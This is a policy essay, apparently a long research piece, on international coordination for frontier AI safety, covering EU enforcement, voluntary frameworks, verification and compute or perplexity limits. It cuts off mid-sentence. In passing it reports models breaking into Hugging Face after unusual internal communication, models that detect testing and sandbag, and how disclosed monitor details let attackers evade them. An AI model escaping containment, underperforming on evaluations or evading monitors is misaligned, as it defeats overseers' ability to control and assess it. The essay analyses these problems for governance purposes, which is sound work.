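Regulatory competition occurs when governments offer lighter rules to attract companies. If one country regulates how developers train models, a developer can threaten to train them elsewhere. Moving is often difficult, because a frontier developer needs data centers, electricity and specialists who may not want to leave, but a government can't be sure that the company is bluffing.

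Rules on sales are harder to escape. According to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), the EU's AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they supply AI systems to the European market or if organizations in the EU use the results. But such rules may not cover models that are not yet on sale. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is therefore unclear whether the Act's safety duties apply during internal tests, when some of the most capable models exist only inside the company.

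The gap may be smaller in practice. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Still, a regulator has to choose between a rule on sales and a rule on training. A rule on sales applies wherever a company trains its models, but it may take effect too late. A rule on training takes effect in time but gives the company a reason to move elsewhere.

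Free riding is another obstacle. A government that pays to test a model helps everyone who uses that model, including people in countries that paid nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the testing to others.

Fear of falling behind can weaken a standard even after a legislature has passed it. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The postponement was part of a package meant to reduce the burden on business. It affects rules for uses such as hiring, not frontier models as such, and does not change the duties of frontier developers.

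### Does safety depend on the best developer or the worst?

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose contribution determines the result. Some depend on the best single effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, it saves everyone, even if the others do nothing. Other goods depend on the weakest link, the country that contributes least. Health workers had to stop smallpox in every country to eradicate it, because an outbreak in one put all the others at risk.

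Safety research mostly needs to be done only once. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception by AI models and publishes it, everyone else can use it. Low cooperation therefore does limited damage, because a rich country or company may find the research worth paying for alone. But the research can still go undone if everyone waits for somebody else to pay, or go unshared if a company keeps a method secret because it also improves its products.

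Containment is more like smallpox eradication, in that success depends heavily on the least careful participant. Suppose ten developers each have a model that could do serious damage if it escaped. Nine of them have a 99% chance of containing theirs for a year, and the tenth has an 80% chance. The chance that at least one model escapes is about 27%. It would fall to 20% if the nine careful developers made their containment perfect, and to just under 10% if the tenth developer instead matched their current 99%.

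Careful developers have a selfish reason to help careless ones, even rivals. Each developer also benefits more from taking precautions when all the others do, which makes containment look more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma.

The comparison with smallpox has limits. A careless developer whose models are years behind the frontier may not be able to do much harm with them. The concern is the least careful developer among those with dangerous models, and that group grows as the technology spreads. Good defenses elsewhere can also make up for some carelessness. An escaped model will do less damage if software companies have already fixed the flaws it would exploit.

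Safety research protects people only when developers use it, and using it can be expensive. For example, another company could get the design of OpenAI's new monitoring system for free and still decide not to spend the computing power it needs. One successful research group can discover a safety method for everyone, but safety also depends on the developer that does the least to apply such methods. Standards matter mainly for getting developers to apply them, which is also where voluntary adoption without a treaty works worst.

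### The Seoul promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best-documented test of voluntary adoption. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* online on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies made the commitments at first, and four more joined later.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would also set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what they would do if a model reached them. If they could not keep the risk below the thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a framework setting this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

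METR keeps a public list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 it showed the following:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document, but no full framework (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

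Ten months after the deadline, twelve of the signers (60%) had published a framework, which was the easiest part of the promise. The same twelve were already on METR's list in March 2025. After that, xAI finished its draft and OpenAI dropped the word "beta" from its framework, but no other company published one.

The deadline seems to have mattered. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Since METR's list was already complete in March, those frameworks must have come out within a few weeks of the Paris summit. The promise can't explain all twelve, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit.

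The content of the companies' frameworks is less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyze and treat risks and who is responsible for them. It compared AI with industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural in such a young field. The more serious finding is that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

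There is less evidence on how companies behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary promises, which found that companies did best at measures for showing where content comes from, such as watermarks, and worst at securing their models' weights. Watermarks are cheap and anyone can see them, while security for weights is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. Weight security is also where the weakest company matters most, because a thief needs to break into only one.

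OpenAI's pause in its work on Astra in August 2026 shows that a safety framework can change what a company does. For most of the other signers, there is little evidence that the Seoul promises produced anything besides documents.

### Europe's code

The EU went further by attaching a voluntary code to a binding law. The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code describes one accepted way of meeting them. A company that refuses to sign has to show that it complies in some other way. The code was published on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

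Twenty-six companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta declined. IBM and Mistral AI signed, although neither had published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. The code requires developers of the most powerful models to have such a framework, so signers that develop these models may adopt one for access to the European market, even if they did not do so after promising two governments.

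Enforcement of the EU AI Act began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model withdrawn. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover and that the evaluation unit has 36 people. Member states were slower to prepare. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point.

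*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, as enforcement approached, OpenAI set out how its existing safety work matched the code. The match could mean that the code improved OpenAI's practices or that its drafters copied what the leading companies already did. In the second case, the code is still useful because it holds companies that enter later to the same practices and makes it harder for the leaders to drop them.

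The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to developers. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents such companies, describes the office as very cooperative until then. It now expected developers to have their documents ready, and it asked those with the riskiest models additional questions.

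The meaning of some duties is still unsettled. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explained how companies should divide responsibility for risk. Someone must own each risk, others must support and monitor the work, and separate people must oversee it and give assurance that it works. A company could satisfy this by drawing an organization chart, but the code also requires it to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. That would be a real change if the AI Office checks compliance.

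The code has so far changed what companies write down, but after four months of enforcement it is hard to tell whether it has changed how they build AI. One early sign is bad. OpenAI had signed both the code and the Seoul promises before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication by the models during tests in May but let training continue. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe that enforcement is slow and short of resources.

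### American state laws

Without a federal law, California, New York and Illinois have passed their own rules for frontier AI. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As passed, it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. These fines are small for these companies, but the law lets courts enforce what was previously a voluntary promise.

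If a company can be punished for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found would then be harder to fix, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the framework's contents that a regulator can check.

The state laws cover more of a model's development than the EU's definition of a model suggests. Huxiu notes that California's threshold includes the computing power used to retrain a model, and that the Illinois act explicitly covers both development and deployment. But the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. Huxiu finds that the laws control training indirectly, through assessments of how companies use their models internally and through yearly outside audits. The audits seem the most likely of these duties to change conduct, because an auditor can compare what a company wrote with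 what it did.

The sponsors of these laws don't consider them enough. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked all frontier developers to negotiate a common limit on their pace that outsiders could verify. The sponsors called coordinated efforts of this kind "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe, but did not want them to replace government action. They also expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

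### China's rules

China is the hardest case for the idea that standards spread by themselves, because its government is wary of foreign rules and its companies can rely on a huge home market. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by the end of 2025. But safety ideas have still spread to China. METR's March 2025 list cites a Carnegie Endowment article on DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, whose own safety commitments mirror those from Seoul.

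The Chinese government has also issued its own rules. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework covers loss of control as well as misuse, but it is guidance, not law. In 2024 the government set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, though most of these were not meant to address safety.

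China's binding rules have changed conduct, but mainly on subjects other than dangerous capabilities. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes Chinese standards for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and "content security", and a draft list of tests that a generative AI model must pass before its developer can register it. A company that needs registration to launch a product has to take these tests seriously, so the government already has a way to stop a release. It has used this power mostly to control what models say to the public, but it could add tests for dangerous capabilities without any other country's agreement.

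Nearly all these rules exclude AI used for defense and national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that such exemptions recur across the countries it covers, as they do in the EU's AI Act. Military AI may have its own rules, but governments often keep them secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether they exist.

### Writing standards together

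Higher cooperation could make standards fit together, so that a test result from one country counts in another. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes three groups of countries that could write them, and rates each on how fast it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work, and how much expertise it has:

| Group | Speed | Acceptance | Expertise | Suitable standard |
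|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies: the EU and the ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Everyone, through the existing international standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The allies could move quickly because they are few and think alike. They could require their own developers to follow the standards they agree on, and other countries might then copy them. But most of the institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff, and China might reject standards it had no part in writing. Since the allies include the United States, their standards could still cover many of the leading developers, though the allies could do little about a careless developer anywhere else.

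In 2024, the main obstacle for the United States and China was American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies. The proposal's starting point has proved a good one, because it is close to the channel for incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on. The two governments still have to define what counts as an incident.

The global option is the easiest to start because the organization already exists. A joint committee of two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had 39 participating members in 2024, with 31 AI standards published and 35 more in preparation. But the committee usually revises a standard every five years, which is far too slow for frontier AI, and it sells most of its standards. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is also an odd first task for the committee, because the American standards agency NIST had judged that the subject needed more basic research before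 anyone could standardize it.

All three groups would produce texts that companies can ignore unless governments write them into law. Setting standards jointly can remove the excuse that countries' rules conflict, but it gives a reluctant country no reason to comply.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose to supply that reason through trade, an idea they take from aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its own airlines, rather than inspecting every airline itself, and publishes the results. It can't punish anyone, but governments can use its standards to decide which airlines to let in. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls short of the international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United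 States. The EU and China have related rules. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the world's largest markets therefore has to supervise them properly.

The system also helps countries that try to meet the standards but fail. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, the agency sent its own staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to help fix the problems. Helping the countries with the weakest oversight makes sense, because everyone who flies is safer if that oversight improves.

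In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments in a similar way. Ports can detain or refuse entry to ships from a country that falls out of compliance. Ships from compliant countries can also face expensive inspections and delays if they have called at a noncompliant country's ports. This gives shipowners everywhere a reason to avoid such a country, even if their own governments take no interest in it.

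For AI, the proposal works as follows:

1. Governments found an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards for developers, data centers and regulators.
2. Each government licenses its own developers and data centers. In the 2023 version, licenses would cover models trained with more than 10^24 operations and data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organization checks whether a country has adopted the standards and can enforce them, and certifies the country.
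4. Certified countries refuse products that contain AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

National regulators would carry out the inspections, so a country with leading developers would not have to reveal its developers' secrets to foreigners. Countries that can't afford a regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies.

Trade sanctions usually fail because each government hopes that another will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues' most original suggestion is to make trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcing the rules would be politically easier than ignoring them. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

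AI differs from aviation in ways that weaken the plan. An aircraft has to land somewhere, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can secretly copy them across a border. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to develop further to work for software. The threshold would also need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

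It is also unclear what a certificate would prove. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests of AI models can't yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. Certifying countries rather than models avoids part of this problem, since an auditor can check whether a regulator has enough staff and legal powers, and whether it uses them, without having to determine whether a particular model is safe. The international body against money laundering already judges countries by results as well as by their laws. But a regulator with excellent procedures and unreliable tests could still approve a dangerous model.

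The largest difficulty is that American models would be hard to replace. An airport that turns away one airline can usually find another to fly the route, but few companies make frontier models, and most of them are American. If the United States refused to join, excluding its models would deprive the other members' own businesses of them. Trager and colleagues warn that even after a successful start, the stronger form of the agreement could break down if a few key markets left.

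They suggest that a small group could begin and let others join later. Uuk reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have called for an international body to monitor AI safety, with the EU's support and despite American resistance to international rules. These countries could form the first group. If they certified each other, they would soon have to decide whether to ban the American models that their own companies use every day.

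## Can rivals check each other without giving away secrets?

A government that limits its own AI will want proof that its rivals are doing the same, but the rivals may be unable to provide it without revealing secrets they have good reason to keep. Arms negotiators have struggled with this problem for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that it explains why states so often pay for arms races that a deal could have prevented.

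A state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect it, so fear of cheating can't fully explain why rivals fail to reach deals. But an inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. A workable deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to deter the monitored state from cheating. Their security requirement is that monitoring must not teach the other state so much that it prefers to break the deal and use what it has learned.

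### When no amount of openness works

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons program costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success in a given period, and success is worth 30 more than getting caught. The average gain from cheating is then 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2.

The state weighs this gain against the reward from the deal. It loses the reward if the other side detects the program or if the program succeeds, since everybody then knows about the new weapons. If the chance of detection is d, the chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9d. A reward of 10 deters the state from cheating if 10 × (0.1 + 0.9d) is at least 2, which requires a detection chance of only 11%. A reward of 5 requires 33%, and a reward of 3 requires 63%.

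More openness raises the chance of detection, but it also raises what the monitoring state could gain by breaking the deal. That state then needs a larger share of the benefits to stay in, so less remains to reward the other for complying:

| Openness | Chance of detecting cheating | Reward left for complying | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites only | 8% | 10 | 11% |
| Visits to declared sites | 25% | 5 | 33% |
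| Visits anywhere at short notice | 55% | 3 | 63% |

In every row, the chance of detection is below the level needed, so these two states will race although both would gain from a deal. Less revealing visits could prevent this. If visits to declared sites left a reward of 8 instead of 5, the chance of detection needed would drop to 17%, so a 25% chance would be enough. A satellite that raised the chance in the first row from 8% to 12% would also be enough.

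History fits this fairly well. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because inspectors might discover how weak its own forces were. The great powers did limit the building of capital ships, the largest warships, which spies could count without permission. Most American-Soviet agreements during the Cold War likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

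Other scholars blame domestic politics more, because hawks in each country reject any deal the other side might cheat on. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks are hard to satisfy only because neither side will accept intrusive enough checks. Hostility alone doesn't rule out a deal. An analysis in the security magazine War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

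### Treaties with inspectors, and one without

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and relies on what its members report about themselves. Despite the convention, the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance because it might reveal proprietary information. Commercial secrets, like military ones, can therefore block verification of a treaty, and AI companies have many such secrets.

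Inspectors don't guarantee detection either. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in its member states, but an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency's inspectors then confirmed the violations and reported them to the UN Security Council, because the agency can't impose penalties itself. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to any of its 193 members, routinely or on suspicion. Syria lost some of its membership rights after it failed to comply with these inspections and used chemical weapons.

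The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons come closest to what two AI rivals would need. Each side watched the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Under the first treaty, each also kept inspectors around the clock at certain sites, where they could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Its successor, New START, dropped the permanent inspectors, perhaps because they were expensive and the two governments had come to trust each other more. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but each had lost much of its ability to check whether the other did.

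A missile is much easier to verify than an AI model because it's large, has one purpose, and can't be copied onto a disk. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma states face with technology that has both civilian and military uses. They want to curb the military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. A data center can train a customer-service model one month and a cyberweapon the next, using the same chips and about the same amount of electricity.

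### What could inspectors look at?

Six kinds of check come up most often, and they differ a great deal in how much they give away.

| Check | What it can detect | What it gives away | How a cheater could get around it | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | Large undeclared stocks of chips | Total computing power, and where to strike | Smuggling, or hiding chips bought before the count | Partly, since new chips are easier to follow than old ones |
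| Power use of data centers | Large sites, and how hard they are running | Little beyond what satellites show | Many small sites, or sites inside other heavy industry | Yes for very large sites, but it can't show what the chips are doing |
| Records of training runs | Runs above an agreed size | Methods and data that rivals want | False or missing records | Only if something else confirms the records |
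| Tests of models by outsiders | Dangerous abilities in the model provided | The model's strengths, and through its answers some of its skill | Providing a weaker model | Partly, with the developer's permission |
| Inspections on site | Hidden chips and false records | The most, possibly including weights | Delay, or refusal of entry | For nuclear and chemical sites, but no AI treaty uses them |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and intentions | Whatever the person knows | Small, closely watched teams | Sometimes, and nobody can schedule it |

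Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine nearly all of these in a draft agreement led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It relies on tracking chips because frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialized, and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and officials would track new ones from the factory.

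Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does roughly 10^15 useful operations per second, a group of 16 would pass the lower threshold in about a week but need two years to reach the higher one. The size limit is therefore a sensible match for the ban, though a cheater with fifty such groups could reach the higher threshold in two weeks if it could train one model across all of them.

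Power use wouldn't reveal those groups. Sixteen H100s draw about as much electricity as a dozen American homes, which would go unnoticed in any office building. A site with 100,000 chips needs as much as a small city. Monitoring electricity is therefore a cheap way to find the biggest projects, but it would work poorly for enforcing a limit as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

Outside testing would reveal less than an inspection if the testers only asked questions and read the answers. Even this worries American developers, because a Chinese tester who sent thousands of questions to an American model could also be gathering training data. Training a model on the answers of a better one is called distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of it in September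 2026. China called the accusation groundless. The developer's own government could run the tests instead and share only the scores, but China would then have to trust an American agency.

Test results are also hard to interpret. Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model can answer biology exam questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. But a failed test is reassuring only if the model showed its full ability. A developer could train a model to do badly, and some models can detect that they are being tested and could score lower as a result.

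Whistleblowers have the strongest record of exposing hidden programs, as the Soviet case shows, but they would not protect both countries equally. An American engineer who learned of a secret project could go to a newspaper, a court or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer would have fewer options and face greater personal risk. Silence from Chinese engineers would therefore reassure American officials less than silence from American engineers would reassure Chinese officials.

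Several weak checks can partly replace an intrusive one. If three checks each have a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. In practice they would often fail together. For example, a military site with smuggled chips, its own power plant and a handpicked staff might escape all three. The checks also need to work quickly, because a rival that learns of cheating too late may have no useful way to respond.

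A device that reports only whether a chip is following the rules would let rivals check each other while revealing less. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would at first distinguish training new models from using existing ones. Members of the agreement would still have to develop these mechanisms. Until they did, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, and Chatham House thinks China can't accept checks that expose model weights or training processes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider the alternative worse because they think a race to superintelligence might end in human extinction. Someone who put that risk at one in a thousand could reasonably refuse the inspectors. Wasil and colleagues similarly expect that how much openness governments allow will depend on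 how dangerous they think AI is.

### Limits on computing power lose their grip

Proposals for international agreements usually define a regulated model by the computing power used to train it. Computing power is easy to count, but experts disagree widely on where to set the threshold. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

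Any limit on computing power goes out of date as software improves, an effect that the research group Epoch AI measures. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below a limit of 10^24 in a little over four years. If it fell to a sixth each year, that would take about two and a half years.

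In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used to train them. Specialists who can't estimate this for a company whose products they use every day are unlikely to do better with a secret program.

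Governments can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. One draft treaty provides for a yearly review, and some researchers want one every couple of months. But a lower threshold covers more developers and smaller sites, so inspectors have more places to visit, and the smaller sites are easier to hide. Better algorithms therefore make an agreement more dependent on the intrusive checks that states are least willing to accept.

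Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, as governments have done for some nuclear and chemical research. This would slow the erosion, but compliance would be much harder to verify than a chip count. A new training method can start as a few lines of mathematics and a small experiment. A government might have to watch the researchers as well as the machines to be sure nobody was working on one.

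### A limit on how well a model predicts

A limit could instead apply to what a model can do, regardless of the computing power behind it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. At each point in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct word or fragment a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

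Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, and would then set the next limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects major new capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

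OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the general idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

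A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it also counts gains from more efficient algorithms. Publishing the score also reveals little, since a rival can't learn how to build the model from one number. Pachocki still had to consider whether to publish OpenAI's figures, because they help competitors judge where the company stands. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures less than two weeks later. Both companies gave up a modest secret without any agreement requiring it, though neither let an outsider check the numbers.

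Developers could also reach such limits quickly. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). At the new pace, OpenAI would cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the old pace, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

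### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Kaplan warns in a post that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways of training models.

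A limit on loss, or perplexity, could miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, so such a limit would have treated them the same, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as frontier capability (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into everything else. The remaining progress might also be riskier, because reinforcement learning has its own safety problems.

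Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model that never uses the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training algorithms and examine its data. Enforcing a limit on a single number would therefore require access to some of the secrets that a developer most wants to keep from a rival.

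Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 125 pieces and the other into 200, their average losses per piece are 0.80 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference. The companies would also need a common test text, because OpenAI measured its models on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare one, though it would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it.

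Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused progress building up while the limit is in place. Companies could keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then leap ahead when the limit rose or somebody broke it. A thief could also take the unused discoveries. But almost every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, and a delay can be worth having even if faster progress follows. Larsen and colleagues therefore support the proposal despite its flaws, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's post doesn't say who that would be.

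Another option is to cap the computing power that companies spend on improving their models, and let them use the rest for safety research or serving customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer rules for telling these uses apart. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Reinforcement learning to improve a model would count toward the cap. But an auditor would need to know what each large group of chips was doing, and that information would reveal a lot about the company's plans to a competitor.

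For now, perplexity looks more useful as a figure that companies publish than as the basis of a treaty. American developers could agree on an auditor that they all trust and could sue. The United States and China have no such auditor, and published figures would not reveal the perplexity of a secret military model.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

Rivals that won't inspect each other can still work together on safety research, and some of it carries little risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) judges each area by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

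A protocol for incidents is the easiest case because two governments can agree on whom to call, how to classify an accident and what to report first without discussing how any model works. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Actual alerts are more sensitive than the protocol, since reporting that a model broke through a certain defense reveals to the other side that the defense is weak.

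Methods for testing models, such as how many times to repeat a question or how to prompt a model to do its best, are mostly safe to share, but the questions may not be. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to cover the steps that stop most people, so it is also a guide to those steps. Governments could compare methods and total scores while keeping those questions secret.

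Research on making models do what people want is harder to classify. Kaplan notes that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems as well as to be honest and harmless. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to customers and to military planners. The country that is behind would probably gain more from sharing the technique. The leading country might still want to share it if it mainly feared an accident in the other country's laboratories, because a rival with more capable but better-controlled models could be less dangerous than a careless one.

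Sharing methods for attacking a model's safeguards, or for monitoring a model at work, adds little to a rival's capabilities but reveals where the defenses are. If OpenAI published exactly what its monitoring system looks for, other developers could copy the system, but an attacker could learn to avoid it. A compromise is to share the general design and keep the details private, as banks do with fraud detection. Details of flaws in widely used open-source software are an exception, because both countries depend on the same code and are safer once someone fixes the flaws.

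Verification research has the most to offer because, when no existing level of openness works for a deal, the two sides need a check that reveals less. Both sides have to understand a monitoring device before they'll trust it, so its design can't be secret. American and Chinese engineers could start by trying to break one on a few old chips, with no frontier model on site, before either government agrees to any limits.

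## Would a country be safer trying to win the race?

A government that doubts it can ever verify a rival's restraint can instead try to build the most powerful AI first and rely on its lead for safety. Many American officials favor this approach. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

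The best-known version of the argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in a 2024 series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. It has four premises:

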